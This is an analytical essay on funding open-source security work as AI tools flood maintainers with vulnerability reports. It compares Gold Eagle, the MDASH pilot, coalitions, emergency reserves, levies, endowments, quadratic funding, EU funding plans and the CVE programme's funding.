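On 14 July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* traces the clearinghouse's legal basis to section 2(d) of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order calls for voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate scanning, check flaws and distribute repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates this work and doesn't order companies to fix anything. The Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA support it.

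The clearinghouse also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire in September 2026. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Even while the law was in force, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Companies have little reason to take that risk for a voluntary scheme unless they expect useful help in return.

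Reports enter through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center developed in 2020. Software analyses and ranks them, then passes them to the centre's staff. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources, and an executive order can't appropriate new money. The clearinghouse could therefore end up like the maintainers it is meant to help, with far more reports and no more staff.

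Experts disagree about how useful Gold Eagle's checking is. Moussouris thinks that removing duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers would be valuable if done well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, says the concern about false reports is a bit outdated because organisations have become much better at filtering AI findings. Both have a commercial interest, since Moussouris advises organisations on handling reports and Chainguard runs a competing initiative. If Lorenc is right, shared triage will save more time by merging duplicates and preparing repairs than by rejecting false reports.

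Gold Eagle may be most useful after a fix exists. The government knows more than a volunteer does about which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and it can warn a power company that wouldn't otherwise notice a library's new release. But it can't set one order of repairs for everybody because, as Luta Security argues, a hospital and a bank face different risks from the same flaw.

A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. Akrites has the same problem, and its platform is based on VINCE too, so one weakness in that software might affect both. The Akrites founders' letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, acknowledges that each additional organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. The PHP flaws became public early after several organisations received advance notice.

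### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and Microsoft have published more about their results. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a repair before contacting the maintainers privately.

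The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. If the other 41 fixes were already visible in the projects' public code, attackers could study them before most users could install them from an official release.

The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. If that means two days of one person's time, checking took about an hour per report. If all seven people spent two days on each project, it took nearly seven hours per report, including time spent on findings they rejected. Either way, repeating this for thousands of projects would be expensive.

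An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a repair. Saving that time on all 99 reports would free up at most 99 hours. The pilot would save maintainers much more if somebody would otherwise have sent them the raw findings, because 2,000 of those at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours. If nobody would have sent them, the pilot gave the six projects 99 extra reports, which may still be worthwhile because it made the software safer. Many people can now run similar scans, so the effect on maintainers' workload is probably somewhere between these two cases.

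The pilot also had unusually good conditions. All six projects had been through GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so their maintainers had recent security training and contacts at the company. A neglected library with one volunteer might have fixed far fewer than 55 flaws, however good the reports were.

### Money, engineers and finished repairs

These programmes have not necessarily delivered all that they have announced. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced the largest sum, $5 billion for Lightwell, which they launched in May. That is around 250 times the roughly $20 million that Alpha-Omega had granted by March. But Lightwell is a commercial effort aimed at Red Hat's business customers, as Poireault reports, so the $5 billion is not a donation to open-source projects.

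Staff are also easy to count twice. Chainguard launched another coalition, Athena, in June, and SecurityWeek notes that many of Akrites' backers were also named as members of Athena. The financial industry and Nvidia each started alliances within weeks. If a bank belongs to three coalitions and lends the same five engineers to each, open source has gained only five engineers. A funder should ask how many hours those engineers work and who decides what they work on.

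Repairs are the best measure of the three, though the available counts aren't directly comparable. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a running total for Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that also helped PHP. One undated count shows 2,036 possible bugs reported across 70 codebases. Projects had accepted repairs for 466 of them, or about 23%, and another 213 proposed repairs were pending. The total includes reports closed during triage, so the share of real bugs repaired may be higher. In the MDASH pilot, maintainers had fixed 56% of the reported flaws. In July, Luta Security found that projects had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported by Anthropic, or about 6%.

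These figures suggest that projects fix more bugs when outsiders bring a checked report and a proposed repair. They don't prove it, because the programmes chose different projects and their reports had been open for different lengths of time. Some programmes may also have reported easier bugs. Following Moussouris's advice to record repair rates before a new programme starts would make later comparisons more reliable.

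Even an accepted fix protects nobody until users install it. Akrites' founders say they will judge themselves by how widely people deploy patches. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (Borek and Linksvayer, 2026) likewise argues that money for maintainers has to go together with responsibility among the companies that run their software. Deployment is a good standard but hard to apply, because open-source projects usually can't see who has updated.

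### When outside help creates more work

A maintainer still has to review an outsider's repair. If ten engineers each send a project ten repairs a month, and each repair takes an hour and a half to review, the reviews take 150 hours, which is one maintainer's whole working month. A maintainer of Netty, a project in the MDASH pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

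Outside teams should therefore include tests with their repairs, agree with the project on a monthly limit, and pay for the maintainers' reviewing hours. They should pay whether or not the project accepts a repair, because paying only for accepted repairs would reward maintainers for approving them.

Some projects may not want the help. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* raises the question of how industry can coordinate repairs without displacing the people who govern a project. The discussion was sharper on the mailing list where Perron answered questions. Eli Schwartz, whom Perez (2026) quotes, blamed AI companies and other Linux Foundation backers for putting users at risk, and had heard that members of Akrites could pay their dues in AI credits. Others on the list discussed whether Akrites might release its own version of a project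 that failed to fix a flaw.

The launch announcement says that repairs will go back to each project "on maintainers' terms". Akrites will act as a maintainer of last resort only where a critical package has no active maintainer. That seems right, because somebody has to repair abandoned code that hospitals still use. But Akrites needs to define "active" carefully, since a library may have no recent changes because it is finished, and a volunteer may take a month off. Before stepping in, Akrites could try to reach the maintainers several times, publish its criteria and offer to hand the project back if they return.

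### Repairs that only customers receive

Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had approached the company with software flaws they had found using AI but weren't equipped to fix. Such a bank can hire a supplier to repair its copy of the software, and the supplier can withhold that repair from anyone who doesn't pay.

Paid repairs aren't always a problem. Volunteers often support only the latest version of their software, while a large company may need to keep using an old one for years. If a supplier adapts a public repair to the old version and charges for it, other users can still protect themselves for free by upgrading. The supplier may also reduce the volunteers' workload by handling that company's requests.

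A supplier may instead find a new flaw and repair it for customers before telling the project. Everyone else is then left without a repair, and an attacker who gets hold of the supplier's version can compare it with the original to find the flaw. Open-source licences generally don't oblige a company to send its changes back to the project. Nothing here shows that Lightwell or Athena withholds repairs this way, and IBM, Red Hat and Chainguard all back Akrites, which promises to send repairs back to the projects. Still, their customers have an obvious reason to want protection before others get it.

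A public funder could settle this in the contract by requiring suppliers to send any repair its money helped produce to the original project, under the project's own licence, no later than they send it to their customers. Suppliers could still charge for adapting the repair to old versions and installing it quickly. The contract should also require them to keep to the agreed release time, since PHP's experience with Chainguard shows that one early release can undo weeks of coordination.

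### Four ways to prepare

A funder can prepare for the next surge by employing a standing team, setting aside a reserve, paying specialists a retainer to keep time available, or helping to run a triage service for many projects. The costs below are illustrative and assume an engineer costs $200,000 a year.

| Design | Cost in a quiet year | Time to start | Chief failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team of four | $800,000, although the team can do other useful work | Days | The team doesn't know the code that needs repair |
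| $800,000 reserve with a preset trigger | Little administration, but the money can't fund anything else | Days to release money, often months to hire | The trigger fails, or there is nobody to hire |
| Retainers for eight specialists at $1,500 a month | $144,000 | One to three days | Every project calls the same people at once |
| Shared triage with three staff | $600,000, but it is rarely idle | Hours for connected projects, months to build | It becomes another queue |

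PHP has the closest thing to a standing team, and Borek and Linksvayer credit its funded engineers with making such intensive repair and coordination possible. But those engineers already knew PHP, and four people hired to cover all of open source would not know most of the code they had to repair. At six hours a report, the four could handle 100 reports a month, enough to cover the shortfall at two projects in OpenSSL's position. A standing team therefore makes most sense for a group of related projects, such as a programming language and its main libraries, where the team can learn the code in quieter months.

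Retainers are much cheaper because they pay only for a specialist's promise to be available. For $1,500 a month, a specialist might agree to start within three days and work up to 100 hours in the following month at a fixed rate. The specialist's employer or other clients would have to agree to this in advance. To be useful at PHP, a retainer would have had to let the specialists drop their other work, not just pay them a higher rate.

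The danger is that surges can hit several projects at once. If ten projects share a specialist and each independently has a 5% chance of needing help in a given month, there is only a 9% chance that two or more will need it in the same month. But one new AI model can expose flaws in all ten during the same week. A fund should limit how many projects rely on each specialist and decide beforehand who gets help first.

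A reserve and retainers work well together, because the retainers provide people and the reserve pays them once they start. Suppose a six-month surge needs four full-time people, and specialists at short notice cost twice the normal rate. Their work would cost $800,000, on top of the $144,000 in retainers. A standing team costs $800,000 every year. If p is the chance of a surge in any year, the reserve and retainers are cheaper on average when

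144,000 + 800,000p < 800,000

which means when p is below 82%. For a project that has an occasional emergency, they are clearly the better choice. If the reports keep coming, as they had at curl until at least October 2026, the project has a permanent job to fill and should hire someone.

Shared triage is best suited to a continuing surge of reports, because a single team can recognise the same flaw in reports to many projects and reuse its tools. The service should send urgent reports straight to a named maintainer, and let projects leave if it slows them down. But it can't replace specialists. A triage team could have told PHP that its memory flaw was dangerous, but probably couldn't have designed the repair.

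### Choosing a trigger

A trigger should measure hours of work instead of the number of reports, because anyone with a language model can produce more reports. One possible rule would release $50,000 when a project's security work exceeds 1.5 times its paid and volunteer capacity for four weeks. In the OpenSSL example, the work is 2.8 times what one person can do, so the project would qualify after the first month. The money would pay for three months of an engineer's time at the normal rate. The people who estimate the hours would also receive the money, so an outside reviewer could check a random sample of ten reports.

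This rule would not have helped PHP in 2024, when the problem was a single stalled fix. A second trigger could release money when a serious flaw has been open for 90 days and the developers say that paid time would help. If the delay is only because they disagree about which fix to use, the fund should offer an outside engineer to help them decide.

Open-source funders have little experience with preset triggers, but the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility shows how they can fail. Its insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died in a second country. It eventually paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but the outbreak didn't meet the conditions until the end of March 2020, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic.

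The facility's conditions were strict because private investors lost money whenever it paid out. A fund for software maintenance has no such investors. If its trigger is too loose, a busy project gets three months of extra help that it could probably use anyway. If the trigger is too strict, reports of serious flaws may go unread while the money goes unspent. The fund should therefore set a low threshold for a small first payment and require stronger evidence before it releases more.

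## Who should pay, and how to make the money last

Somebody has to refill an emergency reserve, and a project that hires a permanent engineer has to pay that person in quiet years too. Companies tend to give after a disaster, and the German contracts last two years at most. Steadier money could come from taxpayers, commercial users, AI developers or donors, who can pay for work directly or build an endowment.

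| Source | Who bears the cost | How predictable it is | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers in the countries that contribute | Good within a budget period, poor across elections | Ministers and officials |
| Compulsory fee on companies | Companies, and then their customers | Good, because it follows sales | Whoever decides how to share it out |
| Gifts from AI developers | Their shareholders and customers | Poor | The donors |
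| Philanthropy | A few foundations and wealthy people | Good until the grant ends | Foundation trustees |
| Endowment | Today's donors | Very good | The endowment's board |

### General taxation

A tax prevents free riding because no firm can save money by leaving others to pay. It also suits software whose failure would harm people who never chose it, such as patients in a hospital that goes offline. SAP, the German software company, argues in a foreword to *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, by Gates, Tridgell and colleagues, that private companies may neglect less visible maintenance. SAP would save money if taxpayers looked after the libraries in its products, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, wants Europe to treat AI-assisted security work as shared infrastructure.

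One objection is that countries can free ride just as firms do. German taxpayers paid to fix old bugs in curl, and everyone else got the repaired version for nothing. A European fund would spread the cost over more of the beneficiaries, but Americans would still pay nothing.

I think the more serious objection is political control.

In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew a $1.5 million proposal to the US National Science Foundation for work on PyPI's security. The terms would have restricted the foundation's diversity programmes, including those the grant didn't pay for, and allowed the government to demand the money back. Earlier that year the US agency that finances the Open Technology Fund cancelled its grant, then reversed the decision after the fund sued. Germany's fund has had no such dispute, but a late federal budget delayed its contracts by months.

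### Charging companies that use the software

In the example of the €200,000 library repair, each of the thousand firms would gain €300 if all paid €200. A compulsory fee would produce that result, because a firm could no longer do better by refusing to pay. It would also put the cost on businesses that profit from the software.

A project can't easily collect the fee itself. Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, argues that projects that restrict free commercial use lose out to projects that don't. In 2021 Elastic changed the licence of its search software to stop Amazon selling it as a service. Amazon started its own version from the earlier open-source code, and Elastic went back to an open-source licence in 2024.

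Seldo would collect the money at the package registries instead. Companies already pay businesses such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype for a dependable supply of packages, so registries could charge them and automatically pass a share to maintainers. This is more realistic than asking thousands of projects to send invoices, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the money. Dividing it by downloads would ignore how neglected each project is, and anyone could increase their share by writing a program to download their own package repeatedly. OpenSSL and curl might also get very little, since they mostly reach users through operating systems.

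A government could charge a levy on software sales and give the proceeds to an independent fund. The European Commission puts the EU's spending on proprietary IT products and services, mostly American, at €264 billion a year. A 0.02% levy on that spending would raise about €53 million a year. Vendors would probably pass it on to customers, who would hardly notice. Getting a new tax through parliament and keeping the finance ministry from spending the proceeds on something else would be harder.

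Some companies already pay voluntarily by buying support. Daniel Stenberg works full time on curl for wolfSSL, and told heise online's *Comment* that wolfSSL's support customers are "by extension" sponsoring the project. This income can last as long as customers renew, but curl's experience in July suggests that even the threat of unanswered security reports brings in few new customers.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

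The Cyber Resilience Act could give companies a stronger reason to pay. It came into force in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must check that the components they use, including open-source ones, don't make their products insecure. They must keep a list of those components and provide free security updates for the product's support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

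Volunteers who publish code without selling it have none of these duties. The Act sets lighter rules for "stewards", such as foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use, and exempts them from fines.

The Act requires manufacturers to give maintainers some help in kind, but not to pay them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, and must share the code for any fix it has written. This should make it harder for suppliers to keep fixes for their own customers.

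The Act could also create more unpaid work. If 1,000 manufacturers each send a library's maintainer a security questionnaire that takes an hour to answer, answering them all would take more than half a working year. Article 25 could reduce this work by allowing voluntary security attestations, which would let a project show many manufacturers the same evidence. If each manufacturer paid €200 for an attestation, the project would earn €200,000. The project can withhold an attestation from companies that don't pay, which it couldn't do with the repair in the earlier example.

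The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has lobbied for attestations as a source of income. Its *OSI welcomes the European Union's “Tech Sovereignty” package* notes that the Commission has promised to speed up the attestation programmes but doesn't explicitly mention funding. A table on the same page nevertheless marks the request as met, which seems premature. The Commission also didn't take up the initiative's proposals to give tax relief for open-source contributions and to favour companies that support the projects they use in public tenders. For now, the Act gives manufacturers a reason to care about maintainers but doesn't require them to pay for the help they ask for.

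### Should AI developers pay for the work their models create?

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has called for a $1 billion public-interest fund anchored by contributions from the leading AI companies, according to the security firm ReversingLabs. Easterly argues that companies whose models find flaws faster than anyone can fix them should invest in repairs on an equal scale. The reasoning is much the same as for making a factory pay for its pollution. An AI company that has to pay for triage has more reason to limit how many unchecked reports its customers can send.

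One objection to charging AI companies is that the flaws already existed. PHP's memory flaw was there in 2024, two years before researchers used AI to build working attacks, and no AI company had put it in the code. Finding flaws also helps defenders, provided they can fix them before attackers exploit them. Charging for each reported flaw would be especially unwise, because companies would pay for telling maintainers about problems while criminals using the same models would pay nothing.

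These replies are convincing about the cost of the repairs themselves, but less so about the added cost of rushing them and handling bad reports. Suppose a library has 100 old flaws that people would have found over ten years, and each costs $2,000 to fix. If a model finds them all in one year, the repairs still cost $200,000 at normal rates, and it is hard to see why the model's developer owes that money. But if the project has to hire specialists at twice the normal rate, it spends $400,000, so the rush adds $200,000. False and duplicate reports add to the bill without making anyone safer. Users benefit from getting the repairs years earlier, but the maintainers have to do the work.

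A fair division would therefore have users pay for ordinary repairs and AI developers pay for triage and the extra cost of the surge. No one can calculate those shares exactly, because several companies' models may find the same flaw and anyone can run an openly available model without telling its developer. A levy on AI companies' revenue would be easier to collect than a charge based on who caused which report, but it would also apply to companies whose products have nothing to do with security.

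There is also no reliable estimate of the total. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough median of $1.9 billion for fixing the exploitable flaws in the open-source software behind the internet. Its 90% range, from $31 million to $168 billion, is wide enough to include almost any proposal, including Easterly's $1 billion.

The AI and cloud companies' $12.5 million grant in March was one eightieth of what Easterly wants. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls such commitments "a genuine start". AWS, one of the donors, accepts that responsibility "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers". But when giving is voluntary, a company can leave its rivals to pay, and the donors decide which projects to help.

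CNCF, the Linux Foundation body that looks after much of the software used in cloud computing, suggests in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that companies could also pay for computing power or professional triage, or release expert employees to work on open source. An AI company that gives credits for its own model may gain a customer, so donating triage or staff time is better evidence that it wants to solve the maintainers' problem.

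### Donations and endowments

Foundations can take risks that governments and companies avoid. They can pay for an abandoned software library with no commercial sponsor, and they don't need to wait for a new law. But a foundation's trustees may move on to another cause, and its grants usually have an end date.

An endowment solves this by investing the donations and spending only part of the returns. To pay out P a year at a spending rate of r, it needs

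E = P / r

An endowment that pays out 4% a year, a common rate, needs $5 million to fund one engineer at $200,000 a year. The engineer can then plan for decades, and no single donor can threaten to stop paying. The Open Source Endowment, which Jonathan Starr runs, is trying this approach. Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) describes a discussion Starr led, titled "Is Open Source Dying?"

The best objection to an endowment is that it helps slowly. If the donors had endowed the $12.5 million, it would pay for two and a half engineers indefinitely, whereas spending it over two years would pay for about 31. During a surge, spending the money quickly is probably better, because a flaw that stays open this year can do damage before the endowment has earned anything. An endowment makes more sense for a small, essential job that will always need doing, such as managing a package registry's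 security reports.

### Quadratic funding

A large donor can also let small donors decide where its money goes. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to do this in 2018, now known as quadratic funding. A project's total is the square of the summed square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here cᵢ is the gift from donor i. The formula gives far more weight to broad support than to one donor's wealth. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project gets $100 and the matching fund adds nothing.

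The formula comes from the Samuelson condition. If donor i gives one more dollar, the project's total rises by about

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ) / √cᵢ

dollars. The donor keeps giving until that increase is worth exactly a dollar to them. At that point, one more dollar for the project is worth √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to donor i. Adding this up over all the donors gives exactly 1, so their combined benefit from another dollar equals its cost. In theory, free riding has disappeared.

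The theory assumes that donors act independently, know what each project is worth to them and don't have to fill the matching fund themselves. Collusion breaks the first assumption. Splitting one gift equally between k accounts multiplies the total by k, so someone with $100 can open 100 accounts, give $1 from each and turn a $100 total into $10,000. An employer could do the same without fake accounts by giving 100 employees a dollar each and telling them where to donate it. Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding for open-source and cryptocurrency projects since 2019, has tried checking donors' identities and reducing the match for people who tend to support the same projects. The second measure also penalises honest donors with similar interests.

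Popularity is a bigger problem for safety. Suppose 2,500 people each give $1 to a well-known app, while 25 companies each give $100 to a library buried inside thousands of programs. Each project has raised $2,500. The formula gives the app $6.25 million and the library $62,500. If the matching fund has only $100,000 and scales every match down equally, the app gets about $99,000 and the library about $950.

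Few people will donate to a library they have never heard of, even if they depend on it heavily. The pattern of GitHub Sponsors donations to Python packages suggests that this would happen in practice. A funder could limit matching funds to a shortlist of critical and neglected projects, but experts would then have done most of the choosing, and donors would add little except information about which projects are best known.

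### Europe's plans, and the money behind them

Gates and colleagues proposed an EU Sovereign Tech Fund in 2025, with a budget of at least €350 million over seven years. That averages at least €50 million a year, about two and a half times the German fund's 2024 budget. The fund would pay for maintenance and security, map dependencies and strengthen the wider open-source community. GitHub helped pay for the study behind the proposal, and its owner, Microsoft, would benefit from publicly funded maintenance.

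Gates and colleagues consider two ways to set up the fund. The EU could pass a law creating a central fund with its own place in the EU budget. This would probably raise more money and attract more attention, but it would take longer and depend on difficult budget negotiations. Or countries could pool their contributions through an existing type of EU body, with additional money from the EU and perhaps industry. This wouldn't need a new law and would make it easier to keep the German fund's flexible way of working. Gates and colleagues don't choose between the two options and say the EU could combine them.

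They also want the fund to be both politically independent and strategically aligned with the EU. These aims may conflict, for instance if officials want to support a European office suite while the fund's engineers would rather repair an American compression library.

Europe has started to pool funding. France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Digital Commons European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) in October 2025. An EDIC is a legal entity that three or more member states can set up with the European Commission's approval. Open Future's *DC-EDIC as an anchor for Digital Commons stewardship* (2026) explains that an EDIC relies on its members' contributions but can also take grants and private money.

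In April 2026 it announced a pilot of the EU Sovereign Tech Fund, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is running. *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026), from the French government's digital directorate (DINUM), lists five members and seven observers. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (June 2026) lists only two observers and describes other countries as interested. By either count, only the five members had committed to the kind of contributions that an EDIC's budget depends on.

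In its Open Source Strategy, published on 3 June 2026, the Commission promises an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. It also promises a list of the most exposed dependencies, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, will help draw up. The component lists that manufacturers compile under the Cyber Resilience Act could provide the data for it. These would improve on public dependency graphs because they cover commercial products whose code is private, though they would not cover software that a bank writes only for itself.

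However, "exposed" may not mean neglected, because the strategy partly aims to reduce Europe's reliance on other countries. The instrument is also meant to let Europe "fork" projects, or copy their code and develop it separately. A fork could keep a service running if a foreign supplier cut Europe off, but it would need its own maintainers. Europe could end up paying for a second version of a library while the original still has only one volunteer maintaining it.

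The strategy's headline figure of €2 billion is an estimate of what all its measures would cost over seven years, including training and help for start-ups. The Commission says that the public and private sectors together "will need" to mobilise this sum, but no one has budgeted it. The Open Source Initiative nonetheless counts it towards meeting the demand for a sovereign tech fund. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, treats it as money the EU aims to mobilise and complains that it is still small. The EU has already allocated €800 million to open source under its current seven-year budget. If public bodies provided 40% of the €2 billion, they would be spending no more than the EU alone does now.

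| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Commons EDIC | Established in October 2025 | Members' contributions and possible grants |
| EU Sovereign Tech Fund pilot | Under way; its survey of needs closed on 30 November | Joint funding from the EU and the German agency, with no total in the announcement |
| Maintenance instrument | Promised in June 2026 | No separate sum in the strategy |
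| List of critical dependencies | Promised in June 2026 | No separate sum in the strategy |
| Full EU Sovereign Tech Fund | Proposal | At least €350 million requested |
| Next Generation Internet | Current projects end by 2027 | About €190 million since 2018 |

The pilot's survey is meant to shape its design and investment priorities, so the pilot has probably spent little on maintenance so far. Larger sums depend on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, especially the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. Open Future's *From disruptive innovation to infrastructure* (2026) described the negotiations as being at an early stage in May. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test* calls the delivery plan plausible "if well coordinated". This is a fair judgement of the institutions, but it does not cover whether they will get the money.

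The annexes to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) also list 14 performance indicators. The most relevant is the share of dependencies on the critical list that the maintenance instrument actively supports. Officials could raise that share by shortening the list or giving every project a tiny grant. Reaching 100% would also mean funding projects that don't need the money. None of the indicators measures how quickly projects fix serious flaws.

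### When new money replaces old money

A new funder may cause existing ones to give less, which economists call crowding out. If a project receives a grant of G and loses a fraction k of that amount from other sources, its budget rises by only

G × (1 − k)

James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found in 2011 that k, the share of a grant offset by lost donations, was about 0.75. At that rate, a €400,000 grant would leave a project only €100,000 better off. Almost all of the loss came from charities cutting back on fundraising after receiving a grant, rather than from donors deciding they were no longer needed.

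The most neglected projects have little existing funding for a grant to crowd out. If a grant had driven away every one of OpenSSL's donors before Heartbleed, the project would have lost only about $2,000 a year. The risk is much greater at a project like Linux, where companies pay many of the engineers and could move some of them elsewhere. A public funder could make its support conditional on those companies keeping their staff on the project. Quintin argues that corporations should contribute both money and people, and this condition would make it harder for them to swap one for the other.

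Public money can crowd out other public money too. If an EU fund spent €50 million a year and Germany closed its own €19.5 million programme in response, open source would gain only €30.5 million.

### Several funders, and a gradual end

Despite the risk of crowding out, a project is safer with several funders. Suppose three funders each provide a third of its budget, and each independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. There is a 27% chance that at least one will leave, but only a 0.1% chance that all three will. With a single funder that has the same chance of withdrawing, the project has a 10% chance of losing everything. The funders need different sources of money, because a fall in AI companies' profits could affect several of them at once. Tax money, company fees and an endowment are much less likely to all fail together.

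Projects also lose income when a grant ends on schedule. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme has funded more than 1,700 projects, and APC's *67 open technology projects awarded NGI grants* reports that NLnet was still choosing new ones in June 2026. All the current projects will finish by 2027, before the next EU budget begins. The Commission says that 74% of projects carry on after their first funding and 32% have found more money. If both figures cover the same projects, at least 42% are carrying on without new funding. Some of their developers may be working for free again, although the Commission presents the projects' survival as a sign of sustainability.

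A funder can end a grant gradually without spending more. Instead of paying €200,000 a year for two years, it could pay €200,000, €120,000 and €80,000 over three, giving the project another year to find other income or train volunteers. This suits work that shrinks over time, such as clearing a backlog, but not a permanent security post. If the project can pay for only 40% of an engineer's time in the final year, it can't expect someone to answer an urgent report on any day of the week.

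The funder of a permanent post should decide on renewal at least a year before the money runs out. An engineer with three months left on a contract will already be looking for another job, and may have accepted one by the time the renewal arrives.

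## Applying these models to other safety public goods

Open-source software is unusually easy for a funder to study because its code, its bug reports and most of the links between projects are public. A funder who wants to protect a DNA-screening service has far less information, and publishing what is missing could help an attacker.

Five questions help to decide whether a funding method from open source would work elsewhere.

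1. Can a funder observe the need? Researchers picked 730 Python packages out of more than 700,000 using only public data.
2. Is there a recipient whom both funders and users can trust? In 2023, a grant to the most active maintainer of xz would have gone to the attacker.
3. Can somebody specify the work in advance? Germany could buy work on 122 listed bugs in curl, but nobody can list next month's security reports.
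4. Can openness cause harm?
5. Is money the main shortage? PHP's foundation had money in reserve while the language's developers disagreed about a repair.

An awkward answer doesn't rule out funding, but it usually changes who should get the money and on what terms.

### The CVE programme's near-lapse

When someone reports a software flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a Windows flaw through which the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. The non-profit MITRE has run the programme since 1999, and the US government has always been its only funder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* calls the programme a global public good and argues that other countries should help pay for it.

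On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE programme would run out the next day. The existing list of vulnerabilities would have stayed online but received no new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the programme, extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), but only for 11 months.

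Alternatives appeared within a day. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes a decentralised numbering scheme from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and plans for a non-profit that could continue MITRE's work. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since launched its own scheme for identifying flaws. None of these has replaced CVE, and the EU's vulnerability database still relies on CVE numbers.

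A project is safer with several funders, but a vulnerability catalogue is probably best with one numbering system. If there are several systems, defenders have to work out whether three warnings concern one flaw or three. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that governments, companies and philanthropies jointly fund one Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would only assign identifiers and keep the records. Each country or region could then build its own services on top.

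CISA objects that private stewards would have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a good argument against handing the list to a company that sells security software, but a much weaker one against handing it to a body that several governments control. CISA also has an interest in keeping the programme. In its 2025 roadmap, the agency was at least considering more varied funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*.

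The immediate danger to the CVE programme's funding has passed. Minutes published by the CVE Board (2026) record an assurance in January that there was no "funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say that CISA used to pay for the programme from leftover funds and now treats it as a protected item in its budget. But the contract is secret, and MITRE has refused repeated requests from a member of the programme's board to see it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the annual budget isn't public either. An outside donor therefore can't tell whether the programme needs more money, or how much of a donation would replace what CISA already pays.

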